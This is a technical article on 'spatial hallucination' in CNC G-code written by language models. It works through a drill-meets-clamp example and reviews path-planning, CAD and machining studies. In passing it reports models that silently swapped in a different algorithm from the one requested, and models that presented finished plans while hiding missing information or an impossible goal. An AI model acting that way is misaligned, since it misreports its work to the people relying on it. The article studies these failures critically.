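# Spatial hallucination in G-code written by language models, and geometric grounding as a remedy

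## What a G-code program tells the machine and what it leaves out

G-code is a text language that tells a computer-controlled machine tool, line by line, where to move and how fast. These computer numerical control (CNC) machines include mills, which cut with a spinning tool, and lathes, which spin the workpiece. Machinists still write some G-code by hand, but more often they use computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software, which computes the tool's movements from a three-dimensional model of the part. Users can now also describe the job in ordinary words and have a large language model write the program.

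That route carries a particular hazard called spatial hallucination. The term generally covers any output that misrepresents space. Here it means a toolpath (the sequence of positions through which the program moves the tool) that passes through space already occupied by something, such as a clamp. The obvious setting is an ungrounded prompt, which states the machining task but not the workspace (the volume the machine can reach and everything in it). The proposed remedy, geometric grounding, ties the toolpath to measured or modelled geometry of the real workspace. The reason for the hazard is easiest to see in G-code itself, which is mostly a list of positions for the tool to move to.

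### How a mill executes a program

A vertical mill holds its cutting tool in a motor-driven spindle that points down at a flat table. Haas Automation's *Mill Programming Workbook* (2015), a beginner's course from a machine builder, explains the axes as three number lines. X runs left to right, Y runs front to back with positive values away from the operator, and Z runs up and down with positive values up. On these mills the table moves in X and Y, but programmers write every coordinate as though the tool moved and the table stood still.

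Each number line needs a zero. The machine has its own, called machine home, which it finds at start-up by driving each axis to a limit switch. Machine home is far from the work and awkward to program from, so the operator sets a second zero, the work zero, usually at a corner or the centre of the stock (the raw material from which the part is cut). In the procedure in Haas Automation's *Mill Operator's Manual* (2020), the operator tightens the material in the vise, puts a pointer in the spindle, moves it by handwheel to the corner, then presses one button to store X and presses it again to store Y. The control, the computer that runs the machine, keeps the result in a table under the code G54. A program line with G54 in it sets the stored point as the zero for coordinates.

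Tools differ in length, so the operator measures Z separately for each one. The operator lowers the tool towards the workpiece until a sheet of paper between them can barely move, then stores that height. The command G43 H01 later applies the length stored for tool 1. None of these measurements appears in an ordinary program, but a wrong one can make a correct program fail. Haas Automation warns against pressing the work-zero button a third time, because the third press loads a value into the Z column and the next run ends in a crash or an alarm.

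According to the documentation of LinuxCNC, a free machine-control program, a line of G-code, or block, consists of words, each a letter followed by a number. In the line G1 X3, G1 commands a straight move at the set speed and X3 gives the destination. G1 can also be written as G01, and G0 as G00.

Most moves in a program use G01 or G00. G01, the feed move, follows a straight line at a set speed, with all axes arriving together, and is normally used for cutting. G00, the rapid move, takes the tool from one cut to the next at the machine's top speed, without cutting. Each command stays in force until another motion command replaces it, so a line may contain only coordinates.

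A rapid move does not always follow a straight line, though. On Haas mills, each axis travels at its own maximum speed and stops when it arrives, so the path generally bends. In a rapid from X0 Y0 to X100 Y40 on a machine with equally fast X and Y axes, the tool moves at 45 degrees to X40 Y40, then covers the last 60 mm along X alone. The straight line between the same endpoints passes through X40 Y16. An obstacle at X40 Y40 would therefore be in the tool's path, even though the line a programmer might sketch passes 24 mm away in Y.

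Other controls behave differently. LinuxCNC coordinates the axes, so its G0 moves in a straight line to the destination. According to Hurco's *G Code Table* for its mills, a setting on the control's parameter screen determines whether a rapid is straight or bent, so the path can't be determined from the program text alone. Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, handles this uncertainty by assuming the worst case, in which the rapid might pass through any point in the box that has the start and the destination at opposite corners.

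The G-code standard RS274-D dates from 1979, but Kramer, Proctor and Messina warned in *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter* (2000) that each maker implements the language differently, so a program written for one company's machine will probably fail on another's.

Between cuts, the tool has to cross the work without touching it, so the programmer picks a clearance height, a Z value to which the tool rises before it moves sideways. A low height saves time, but the tool may need a higher one to pass over whatever sticks up, such as a fixture (any clamp, vise or plate that holds the stock in place). Haas Automation offers this choice in its canned cycles, single commands that carry out a whole operation, such as drilling, at every position that follows. The code G99 returns the tool only to a low plane after each hole, while G98 returns it to the height at which the cycle began. In its manual, Haas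 gives clearing clamps and fixtures as a reason to use G98.

### The two-hole plate

A small job shows what can go wrong. All dimensions are in millimetres. A plate spans X 0 to 100 and Y 0 to 60, with its top at Z0. One clamp holds it down at the left edge, and above the plate's surface that clamp fills X -20 to 12, Y 20 to 40 and Z 0 to 15. A drill of 3 mm radius has to make two holes, each 10 mm deep, at X6 Y10 and X6 Y50. The clamp sits between them. Neither hole is too close to it: when the drill stands over either position, 7 mm of free space separates its edge from the clamp. (The drill also has to stick out of its holder by more than 25 mm, or the wider holder could touch the clamp while the tip is at the bottom of a hole. Assume that it does.)

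Here is a program for the job, in the style of a Haas mill and without coolant.

```
N10  G21 G90 G54
N20  T1 M06
N30  S1500 M03
N40  G00 X6. Y10.
N50  G43 H01 Z5.
N60  G01 Z-10. F100.
N70  G00 Z5.
N80  G00 X6. Y50.
N90  G01 Z-10. F100.
N100 G00 Z5.
N110 G53 G49 Z0. M05
N120 M30
```

The N words only number the lines. N10 selects millimetres (G21), sets coordinates to be measured from zero rather than from the last point (G90), and selects the work zero stored under G54. N20 puts tool 1, the drill, in the spindle. On a Haas mill, the Z axis ends a tool change at machine zero, well above the table. N30 starts the spindle at 1,500 revolutions a minute.

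N40 moves the drill at rapid speed to the first hole position, still high above the plate. N50 applies the stored tool length and lowers the tip, also at rapid speed, to 5 mm above the plate. N60 cuts the hole by feeding the drill straight down to Z-10 at 100 mm a minute. N70 raises the drill out of the hole to Z5.

N80 then sends the drill to the second hole at full speed with its tip at Z5. The clamp reaches up to Z15, so the lowest 10 mm of the drill hits it. The drill's leading edge is 3 mm ahead of its centre and meets the clamp's near face, at Y20, when the centre reaches Y17, 7 mm into a 40 mm move. A drill this thin will almost certainly snap. Bent rapids don't cause this collision, since only Y changes and every machine takes the same path.

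If the drill had got across, N90 and N100 would have drilled the second hole and withdrawn the drill, N110 would have raised the spindle to machine home and stopped it, and N120 would have ended the program.

Changing one number fixes the program. If N70 reads G00 Z20., the drill crosses 5 mm above the clamp. N90 then takes 18 seconds instead of 9, because the drill feeds down through 30 mm instead of 15. A second rapid move down to Z5 before the cut would recover most of the added time.

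Whether a different repair is safe depends on how the machine carries out rapid moves, which the program does not specify. This repair leaves N70 unchanged and changes N80 to G00 X6. Y50. Z20., so that the drill climbs while it crosses. Hurco specifies that when a rapid takes the tool away from the part, Z moves first and the other axes follow, so on such a mill the drill rises to Z20 before it crosses and clears the clamp. On a Haas mill the axes start together. If Y and Z are equally fast, the tip has climbed only to Z12 when the drill reaches the clamp, and it strikes 3 mm below the top. Under coordinated motion, as in LinuxCNC, the tip has climbed to less than Z8 at that point, so the drill also hits the clamp.

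Nothing in the text of the original program reveals its error. The syntax is right, the holes are in the right places and at the right depth, and no rapid goes below the surface of the plate except to leave a finished hole. Without the clamp, the same twelve lines would make two good holes. Someone who proofreads the program without looking at the machine has no reason to object to Z5, which is an ordinary clearance height. Even a dry run on the screen may not help. The graphics mode that Haas Automation describes runs a program without moving the machine and draws the tool's path, with feed moves in black and rapids in green, so N80 would appear as a short green line from one hole to the other. To catch the collision, a person or a piece of software has to compare that line, widened to the thickness of the drill, with the clamp's position, which has to come from a source outside the G-code.

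### Where the missing information normally comes from

The clamp is the most dangerous omission, but the twelve lines also leave out the plate's size, the drill's radius and any description of the machine. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) points out that G-code has no built-in representation of the geometry being made, and likens it to assembly language, the low-level code in which programmers address a processor one instruction at a time. Haas's own sample programs begin with remarks in brackets which state, for example, that the origin is at the top right corner of the part or that tool 1 is a half-inch end mill. Those remarks help whoever sets up the job but have no effect on the motion.

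Lee's proposed collision checker illustrates how much a G-code program leaves out. Its first step takes the G-code as input, but the user has to supply the fixtures, the stock and the tool separately.

Machinists who write G-code by hand remember this information or can see it on the table. Haas Automation gives the example of a square aluminium block with a flange along each side and two holes to drill in each flange. If the program lists only the eight hole positions, the tool takes the shortest path from the second hole to the third, which runs through the corner of the block. An extra line, X5.5 L0, prevents this by sending the tool past the corner first (L0 means "do not drill here"). The programmer added the line because they knew about the corner. Anyone who copied the program for a differently shaped block would copy the detour too, and nothing in the code would show what it was for.

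With CAM software, a person enters much of the same information before any G-code exists. The programmer loads a model of the part, defines the stock around it, places the work zero, picks tools with their diameters and lengths, and chooses the operations and clearance heights. The software computes the toolpath and can simulate the cut. Post-processing then writes the result in the particular machine's dialect. According to Lee, industry also usually checks for collisions with geometric simulation. Such simulation finds collisions only among objects that someone has modelled. If the programmer leaves out the clamp, CAM software can produce the same strike as the handwritten program, and the machinist at the machine is the last person who might notice.

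The preparation that CAM software requires is a large part of why people want a language model to write G-code instead. Abdelaal and colleagues list the drawbacks of CAM packages such as Fusion 360 and Mastercam as slow set-up, a steep learning curve, licence costs and dependence on one vendor. They were presenting an alternative, so they had a reason to stress these drawbacks, but CAM does require real set-up work. Set-up is also when the user models the stock and clamps in the software, if they are modelled at all.

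The part model often reaches the CAM software as a STEP file, a standard format for exchanging three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD) models. A STEP file of the finished plate would give its outline and the position, diameter and depth of both holes. It would include the clamp only if the designer had drawn it too, which part designers usually have no reason to do.

Solid models in STEP files commonly use boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes a solid by the surfaces, edges and corners that enclose it. Before drilling, the plate has six flat faces, twelve edges and eight corners, and each hole adds a cylindrical wall and a bottom. Software can use this description to compute whether a point lies inside the solid and how far it is from the nearest face, which is impossible from the program text alone.

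Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique from language-model research, looks up relevant text or data and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. GLLM, which Abdelaal and colleagues built to turn plain-language instructions into G-code, uses RAG to draw on PDF documents that define the G-code commands and describe the target machine. A model could learn from such documents whether rapid moves on a given mill run straight, but not where an operator bolted down a clamp this morning.

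## Why a model plans as if the workspace were empty

If someone asked a language model for the two-hole program without mentioning the clamp, the same twelve lines would be a reasonable answer. Lee (2026) claims more generally, in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, that a model given an ungrounded prompt frequently works as though it had an "infinite, obstacle-free workspace".

Lee does not measure how often this happens. The paper names no model that behaved this way, lists no prompts, and gives no collision counts, either its own or from other work. It does demonstrate how to extract dimensions from a STEP file, but that is a different step, and Lee says experimental validation of the complete system is still to come. Lee's "frequently" is therefore an impression. It is plausible, but the paper doesn't show whether the rate is one program in three or one in thirty, or whether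 newer models do better.

It also doesn't explain why this happens. Lee blames the models, saying they "lack inherent spatial awareness". But the same paper notes that a sound toolpath can still end in a collision if someone has changed a fixture or the size of the stock. Even a planner with perfect spatial awareness would fail in that case, because it would be missing information. Models may also pick up the habit from the programs they were trained on.

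The two explanations call for different fixes. Better geometric reasoning won't help a model avoid a clamp that is missing from its input, and adding the clamp to the input won't be enough if the model still generates a toolpath that runs through it.

### Two uses of one term

Deng, Ou and colleagues used the phrase "spatial hallucination" about mazes in *Can LLM Be a Good Path Planner Based on Prompt Engineering?* (2025, first circulated in 2024), before Lee applied it to machining. They never define it exactly, but they link it to a poor grasp of how places relate to each other, which shows up as a tendency to head straight for the goal and ignore obstacles. In their preliminary experiments, for example, the model treated the coordinates (1,0) and (1,1) as much alike and drifted towards (1,1), which led to dead ends. They use a separate term, "context inconsistency hallucination", for a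 model that contradicts its prompt during long reasoning, such as by entering a cell that the prompt has declared closed.

In those mazes, the prompt lists every obstacle. Lee also uses "spatial hallucination" for a model that has received no list. So the term covers both getting a known space wrong and having to fill in an unknown one. Defining it by its result, a toolpath through occupied space, avoids the ambiguity but leaves the cause unexplained.

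### The request leaves out the clamp

Suppose the request gives only the size of the plate, the drill, and the position and depth of both holes. Neither a model nor an experienced machinist who got the request by email could work out from this where the clamp is. But the machinist would know that something has to hold the plate, since a loose plate would spin with the drill, and would probably write back to ask what. The request therefore implies that the workspace contains an obstacle, but doesn't give its position.

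Whether the resulting program counts as a hallucination is debatable. The word ordinarily refers to false or unsupported claims in a model's output, such as a reference to a court case that never took place. The Z5 in line N70 is not a claim about clamps. It is consistent with the request, and it would be safe on a vacuum table, which holds the plate from below. The argument for calling the program a hallucination is that G-code has no way to mark a move as provisional. The machine moves to the programmed height whether or not anyone has checked it, so presenting a program as finished implies that it is fit to run.

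"Failure to ask" seems the better description because it identifies the step that went wrong. The model could have told from the request that information was missing, but it filled the gap without saying so. Lee did not test whether models ask about fixtures, so this is an argument rather than a finding.

*Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2023) provides the nearest evidence, from tests in which GPT-4 planned routes across small grids. In some grids, obstacles cut off the goal, so the right answer was that no route existed. GPT-4 produced a route every time under all six prompts, although three of the prompts included two worked examples with an unreachable goal. GPT-4 is an old model, and an unreachable goal isn't the same as an unmentioned clamp, but the behaviour is similar because the model returns a complete plan when it should report a problem.

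A careful model has a few ways out. The best is to ask for the setup before writing anything. For this job the questions are short:

- What holds the plate, where is it, and how high does it stand?
- How far does the drill stick out of its holder?
- Which machine will run the program?

The last question matters because the answer settles the travel limits and the shape of the rapid moves.

If the user wants a draft at once, the model can state its assumption instead, in a form that an operator can check. During N80 the drill sweeps the space from X3 to X9 and from Y7 to Y53, at every height above Z5. A remark at the top of the program could therefore read:

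```
(ASSUMES NOTHING TALLER THAN 5 MM ABOVE THE PLATE
 BETWEEN X3 AND X9, Y7 AND Y53)
```

The operator could see that this is false by looking at the table, but only if they had read it. The holder is wider than the drill and would need its own line. A remark such as "check for clamps before running" would be much less useful, because it applies to any program and gives the operator nothing specific to look for.

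The model can also choose moves that depend less on the missing facts. If the drill rose to machine home between the holes, as it already does in N110, it would clear a clamp of any ordinary height. At a rapid speed of 15 m a minute, moving 300 mm up and 300 mm down takes 2.4 seconds, plus a little for acceleration. That is little time for two holes, but it would add about eight minutes on a plate with 200. Rising to home also would not help if a clamp covered one of the hole positions, because the drill has to come down there anyway.

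### What the training programs leave out

The most likely reason a model fills the gap with Z5 instead of asking a question is its training data, but this is an inference that nobody has tested directly for G-code.

G-code files seldom come with a description of the setup. Even with comments like those in Haas Automation's samples, a reader would not know where the clamps were. A program that ran safely at Z5 because the clamps sat low looks the same as one that ran safely because there were no clamps. Crashes probably leave little trace in the files either, since a shop corrects the program and carries on. A model that learns to continue such text would learn that a drill rises a few millimetres and moves to the next hole, because most programs move the drill that way.

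Research on other tasks lends this some support. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the planning experiments in *Deconstructing Spatial Complexity* mainly to two dimensions because, they said, large collections of purely textual descriptions of three-dimensional environments are scarce. If researchers looking for such descriptions could not find enough, a general training set probably contains few descriptions of vises and clamps paired with programs that avoid them.

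The other is a controlled experiment on part shapes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchCAD*, trained the same small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on two versions of a collection of programs that build mechanical parts. One version covered all 106 families of parts, such as gears, springs and brackets, and the other left out ten. On parts from those ten families, the model that had seen them scored 0.82 out of 1 and the other scored 0.46. A gap in the training data can therefore lower a small model's score by nearly half. However, the experiment withheld whole shapes, whereas with a missing clamp the training data has plenty of examples, but each omits the clamp that would explain it.

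A simple experiment could separate habit from poor geometry. The tester would add the clamp's coordinates to the request and check the height of the sideways move. If the model now writes Z20, the missing coordinates were the only problem. If it still writes Z5, the tester could show it line N80 and ask whether that move hits the clamp. A correct yes would point to habit, since the model can do the calculation but did not apply it while writing the code. A wrong answer would suggest that the model gets the calculation itself wrong.

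### When the prompt states the obstacle

Researchers have tested that calculation mostly on grids. The prompt gives the grid's size, the start, the goal and the blocked cells, and the model has to return a list of moves. Aghzal, Plaku and Yao built one of the earlier tests, using 6-by-6 grids with one to five obstacles, and ran GPT-4 on 336 unseen cases.

The maze study by Deng and colleagues used Baidu's ERNIE-Bot 4.0, and the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Three prompting methods appear in both studies. A plain prompt asks for the route directly. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model reason step by step before answering. ReAct alternates reasoning with moves and feedback from the environment. The table gives the share of cases in which the model reached the goal.

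| Study | Grid | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues, GPT-4 | 6×6, 1 to 5 obstacles | 54.2% | 78.7% | 96.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 5×5 mazes | 11.4% | 15.0% | 17.4% |
| Deng and colleagues, ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 10×10 mazes | 9.1% | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 10×10 mazes, 40% blocked | 23.7% | 43.1% | 53.8% |

The rows differ in model and layout, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Reasoning before answering helped in every case. GPT-4 reached 96.1% with an outside program detecting collisions. In the version of ReAct that Aghzal and colleagues used, the environment warned GPT-4 whenever it was one step from an obstacle and let it revise its plan up to three times.

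The 54.2% comes from a plain prompt with 15 worked examples. With ten examples, GPT-4 often failed to reach the goal. With 15 it got there more often, and most of its remaining failures were routes that ran through an obstacle. The extra examples helped it reach the goal but didn't teach it to avoid obstacles. Overall, about a third of the routes from plain prompts hit something or left the grid. The routes through obstacles are the closest match in the older work to a drill that reaches the right hole but hits a clamp on the way.

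Deng and colleagues tried to fix this by changing how the maze was described. They replaced each cell's coordinates with a letter and listed only the pairs of letters between which the model could move, so the text no longer mentioned obstacles. With a plain prompt, this raised success from 11.4% to 25.3% on 5 by 5 mazes, but only from 9.1% to 10.1% on 10 by 10 mazes. Their full method reached 85.6% and 64.7%. It added Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and keeps a table of how well each move has turned out. The method included these values in the prompt, and it started the practice close to the goal and worked backwards. So most of the improvement came from practice with feedback. That could work in a simulator that contains the clamp, but on a real mill the failed attempts would break drills.

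Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, found that language models navigated a grid better with explicit coordinates, which make up most of G-code, than with a text drawing of the grid or a description in prose. Models from the Llama 3 family had to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid, and each format gave them the same facts. With coordinates, the largest model, which has 90 billion parameters, reached the goal in 98% of trials. A model with 8 billion parameters reached it in 66% of trials with coordinates and 30% with the best of the other formats.

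The two results are compatible because Martorell's grid had no obstacles. A model there only has to compare two pairs of numbers and move to reduce the difference, which coordinates make easy. A list of open connections helps a model find a way around obstacles. A G-code program has to reach its target and avoid obstacles, but coordinates only make explicit the information needed to move toward the target.

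Martorell also found units in the 8-billion-parameter model whose activity tracked the position on the grid however the prompt described it. Some of these units were more active when the model worked on unrelated spatial questions. That counts against the strong form of Lee's claim, that language models have no spatial awareness of their own. The evidence is correlational, though, and most of the internal representation changed with the format of the text.

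### Training and decomposition

Later work has tried to improve the planning itself. Wang and colleagues had the model split a route into stages by picking a few intermediate points. The model then plans each stage separately, using a cut-down map of the area around it. If a stage proves impossible, the system merges it with the next one and tries again. They then used reinforcement learning to train the part that picks the points. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely.

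On the 10 by 10 mazes, the complete system reached the goal in 61.4% of cases. Splitting the route without any training already gave 54.5%, so training added only about seven percentage points. Training mainly affected route length, raising the share of routes that were as short as possible from 14% to 48%. On floor plans of real buildings, drawn as 20 by 20 grids, the full system scored 62.7%, compared with 1.3% for the untrained model with a plain prompt. These are large gains for a small model, but they still leave more than a third of the routes unfinished. Wang and colleagues left out large commercial models because they wanted something that could run on a robot.

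In *From Building Blocks to Planning*, Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B single operations on shapes drawn in text characters, such as shifting a shape by one cell or turning it by 90 degrees. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to chain up to five of them. The test had two versions, and the difference between them matters for G-code. The model either got an updated drawing after each operation or saw only the original drawing and a list of what it had done so far.

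The trained model scored 2.457 out of a possible 2.7 points with updated drawings and 1.717 without them. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning without the lessons in single operations scored 1.626 with updated drawings and below zero without them. These puzzles had no obstacles, but the version without updates resembles writing a G-code program, where nobody redraws the table after each line. By the time the model writes N80, it must have kept track that N70 left the drill at Z5.

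Some of this may no longer apply to the best models. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on a harder task than the early grids. The map had 19 by 21 cells, most of them hidden at the start, and each move revealed the cells within two steps of the robot. The models could not write code or use tools, and they had 400 moves to reach a goal about 25 moves away. Models trained to reason at length before answering reliably reached it on all three layouts. GPT-5 succeeded every time on the medium-difficulty layout with almost no collisions, though its routes were longer than necessary. Models without that training were inconsistent, and some moved in loops because they favoured moves up or to the right.

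This result supersedes the scores from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 failed on nearly half of its 36-cell grids even though it was told where the obstacles were, while GPT-5, no longer a recent model, coped with a map eleven times as large that it could not see in full. The fairest comparison is with the 96.1% that GPT-4 reached under ReAct, since Sandfuchs and colleagues also gave their models a fresh map after every move. By that comparison, the progress is more in the size and difficulty of the map than in the success rate. Small models still do much worse. Qwen3-4B scored only 23.7%, and a workshop that wants to keep its part files in-house may well be running a small model.

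Collisions also mattered less in the scoring than they would on a machine tool. When the simulated robot walked into a wall, it stayed where it was, received a message and lost one of its 400 moves. A drill that hits a clamp at full speed can't just carry on with the next move. For machining, the number of collisions therefore matters more than the share of runs that eventually reach the goal, and even "almost none" is too many if nobody checks the program.

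### Letting the model write the planner

A model can also write a program to plan the route instead of planning it in its own text. Chen, Su and Cummings (2025), in *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, asked six models to write Python programs that would find a path on a 20 by 20 grid. The obstacles were rectangles, defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners, and the path had to stay 0.5 units away from them. Each model had up to five attempts to produce a workable program.

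The results depended heavily on the algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route by spreading outwards from the start, always extending the shortest route found so far. Five of the six models wrote a version that worked on all three test maps at the first attempt, while Gemini's program crashed on the hardest map. No model succeeded with the Voronoi method, which keeps the route as far as possible from all obstacles. Five quietly substituted another algorithm, and Gemini's output was unusable.

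The remaining method, the rapidly exploring random tree, grows branches towards random points until one reaches the goal. Chen, Su and Cummings ran each model's program 100 times. On the hardest map, Grok 3's program found a path in every run, while the others succeeded in 77% (Copilot), 62% (DeepSeek), 57% (Mistral) and 16% (GPT-4o) of runs. Gemini again produced nothing usable. Three of the programs never checked the edge of the grid, so their paths could leave it. On a mill, such a path would move beyond the machine's travel.

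Success roughly followed the amount of example code online. A search of Stack Overflow and GitHub returned 1,242 results for Dijkstra's algorithm in Python, 439 for the random tree and 142 for Voronoi. Chen, Su and Cummings infer that models rely on existing code and do not understand algorithms. Three algorithms are too few to establish that, and Dijkstra's is the simplest of the three. All six models are now well out of date, so their failure rates may not hold for current models.

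The finding about the 0.5 gap is the more lasting part of the study. Every working program for Dijkstra's algorithm or the random tree kept this gap. Once the model had written a correct clearance rule, the computer applied it to every step of the path, so the model could not leave it out partway through.

### What a grid leaves out

The grid tests also treat the traveller as a point, but a drill has width. If a program routes the drill around the clamp instead of over it, the drill's centre might pass at X13. The clamp ends at X12, so a point would get through, but the drill's edge would reach X10, 2 mm inside the clamp. The centre has to stay beyond X15, and the holder needs even more room.

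A flat grid has no height, so the only way past an obstacle is around it, whereas a machinist would first think of going over it. A model could score perfectly on mazes without ever comparing a clearance height with the top of a clamp, and that comparison determines whether the tool clears the clamp on the two-hole plate.

A mill also changes its surroundings as it cuts, while the walls of a maze stay put. With the drill over the first hole, the line G00 Z-5. is harmless after N60 because the hole is already there, but before N60 it would drive the drill into solid metal at full speed. A model that writes a long program has to track what material is left at each line. The small model of Tahmasbi and colleagues lost almost a third of its points on this kind of tracking.

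Machining also requires more precision than a grid test captures. In a grid, a cell is either free or blocked, and a route through the cell next to an obstacle is as good as any other. In machining, the gap between the tool and the obstacle might be 7 mm or 0.1 mm. Lee says that language models tend to plan with no margin, so their paths clear obstacles by a fraction of a millimetre and small deviations of the machine cause collisions. This is plausible, since the shortest path round a corner touches the corner, but Lee gives no measurements for this either, and a grid test could not provide them.

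### Evidence from three-dimensional design

Tests of computer-aided design come closer in some of these respects, because they use solid bodies with real dimensions. Typically, a model writes a program that builds a part, and software compares the result with a reference. Many use CadQuery, a Python library for building solids. Putting a hole on the correct face of a bracket takes much the same arithmetic as finding the top of a clamp.

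In May 2026 the best general-purpose models were poor at writing CAD programs from pictures. When Zhang and colleagues gave them four views of a part and asked for the CadQuery program, the highest overall score was 0.318 out of 1, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models usually got the overall form right but missed threads and chamfers. Some built nearly the right shape in the wrong orientation, as when GPT-5.3 extruded a bearing cap from the XY plane instead of the XZ plane. Somebody can rotate the part in a design file, but a toolpath with the same mistake would cut in the wrong direction.

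The same models did much better with text. On questions about a part's dimensions and features, the best score was 0.838 when the model could read the part's program and 0.587 when it had only pictures. With blank pictures the score was still 0.375, so guessing alone can produce a fair score. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a specific change to an existing program, GPT-5.3 scored 0.865. These results are encouraging for machining, where the model would normally receive a clamp's position as numbers.

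Scores have risen since, although they aren't directly comparable because each new test has its own tasks and scale. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) ran 13 systems on 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The systems were agents, so they could run their code, look at the result and try again. The best in September 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, scored 61.0% overall and 84.7% on the 40 tasks that started from a dimensioned engineering drawing.

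Those figures put its average on the 60 text tasks below 50%, which seems to contradict the finding that text is easier. The grading may partly explain this. One text task specifies 86 dimensions, and the grader gives credit for a dimension only if it can find that dimension in the structure of the model's file, so a part could have the right shape and still lose points.

The tolerances in this test are fairly strict, but they are relative. A solid gets full marks for volume if the error is at most 0.1% and none if it is 1% or more. If the two-hole plate were too long but otherwise correct, it would get full marks for an error of up to 0.1 mm and none from 1 mm. Moving a hole sideways by a millimetre would not change the volume, so other checks have to catch it. A machinist who needs to know whether a drill clears a clamp needs the position of each surface in millimetres, which an average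 over many similarity measures doesn't provide.

Measuring tools seem to help a great deal. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the leaderboard of BenchCAD 2.0, the October 2026 successor to the test by Zhang and colleagues, scores above 0.59 when rebuilding parts from four views. The paper's system scored 0.933 with a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, though it had an easier starting point because it received the part's surface as a mesh instead of pictures. But the same small model in an ordinary coding agent, without the instruments for viewing and detecting features, scored only 0.790 as the best of two attempts and returned nothing for two of the 23 parts.

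*CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test to a plate with a clamp on it. Thirteen of its 85 tasks require whole assemblies, with an average of 262 components that must be in the right places and touch where they should. For single parts, some of the hidden checks mark regions that must stay clear of material. Six agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 0.293 and 0.727 over all the tasks, so even the best current systems make many geometric errors on complicated parts. The two-hole plate is far simpler than anything in that collection, and a current model could very probably build it and its clamp without a mistake. But the tests don't involve motion, so an agent could place both bodies to the micrometre and still send the drill across at Z5.

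## Errors found when models write or edit machining programs

Studies of machining programs are fewer and smaller than the grid and CAD tests, but they move a tool, either in simulation or on a real machine. Most ask a chatbot for a program to machine one part, then run that program in simulation software. None of the studies tests for the error that would break the drill on the two-hole plate.

### Writing a program from a description

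The most detailed account is by Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, on programs for machining a cube with 150 mm sides. The program had to mill 1 mm off the top of a slightly taller block, drill four holes near the corners, each 16 mm wide and 50 mm deep, and make a 12 mm hole through the centre with a recess 25 mm wide at its mouth. The prompt described the part, the machine and four tools, and specified the units, the coordinate system and how to apply tool lengths. Šket and colleagues then simulated each program in Siemens NX, a CAM package.

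GPT-3.5 never produced a fully working program. In its best attempt at the cube, the tool collided with the workpiece, some arcs ran the wrong way, and the cutter went over some places twice and missed others. The model could manage programs that only drilled holes. GPT-4o's program made the right part in simulation, and Šket and colleagues call the program ready for direct use on a machine.

That goes further than the simulation can support. Their description of the NX set-up includes the block and the tools but no vise or clamps. It lists the tools' diameters, feeds and cutting speeds but not their lengths, although the 12 mm drill has to go through 150 mm of material. If the drill were shorter than that, its holder would hit the block before the drill broke through.

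In another phase of the study, Šket and colleagues planted three errors in a working program and asked each model to find them. They left out the command that starts the spindle, turned a feed move into a rapid, and changed a spindle speed of 7,160 revolutions a minute to 716,000. GPT-3.5 answered that the program was fine. GPT-4o found and corrected all three errors, and its version ran properly in NX. GPT-4o also explained the program line by line when asked, while GPT-3.5 skipped many lines, including some of the cutting moves. Finding these three errors takes only the program and a description of the part, which would not be enough to find a clamp strike.

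Trade-press tests of the same generation of models found simpler errors. In Modern Machine Shop's *Can ChatGPT Create Usable G-Code Programs?*, Mike Wearne, who makes teaching material for CNC programmers, asked ChatGPT to program simple jobs such as drilling four holes. The free version got the structure right but left out tool changes and spindle speeds. Wearne gave GPT-4 an A for simple parts but thought it would fail at clearing out a large pocket.

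*Rapid G-Coding* (2025) tested three AI tools on about a dozen parts, giving each tool a written description and a dimensioned drawing. It compared the tools' code with an expert's and ran it on virtual machines, and found that about 20% of the commands were wrong.

The percentage of wrong commands is a poor measure of how dangerous a program is, though. The two-hole program has 31 words, not counting line numbers, and only one is wrong, the Z5 in N70. The error rate is 3%, but the drill will crash. A program with 20% of its commands wrong might only stop with an alarm on the first line.

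Two other studies focus on prompt wording. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering for Generating G-Code to Program CNC Milling Machines*, Morano Okuno (2025) of Tecnológico de Monterrey gave one language model a series of prompts to find out which milling operations it could program, and then recommended a sequence of steps for users. The abstract mentions problems in the resulting programs but doesn't list them or name the model.

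Eniş, Soyer and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive analysis of large language model capabilities in face milling operations domain*, compared three prompting styles: a bare question, a question with worked examples, and a prompt that has the model explore several lines of reasoning. The tasks included interpreting G-code, recommending cutters and calculating machining parameters for face milling, which means flattening the top of a part. They checked the answers against CAM software and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real process. They found the models promising but still dependent on extra input from the operator. Their abstract gives no error counts or model names. A model could also choose the right cutter and speed but still write a toolpath that hits the vise.

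### Editing a program that already works

Editing a CAM program seems safer than writing one from scratch, because the program already has sensible clearances. In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), two researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca programmed an aluminium part in SolidCAM, a commercial CAM package, and cut three copies on a Haas VF-3 mill. They then asked ChatGPT to rewrite the program for better quality and a shorter cycle time, and cut three more copies with the revised code.

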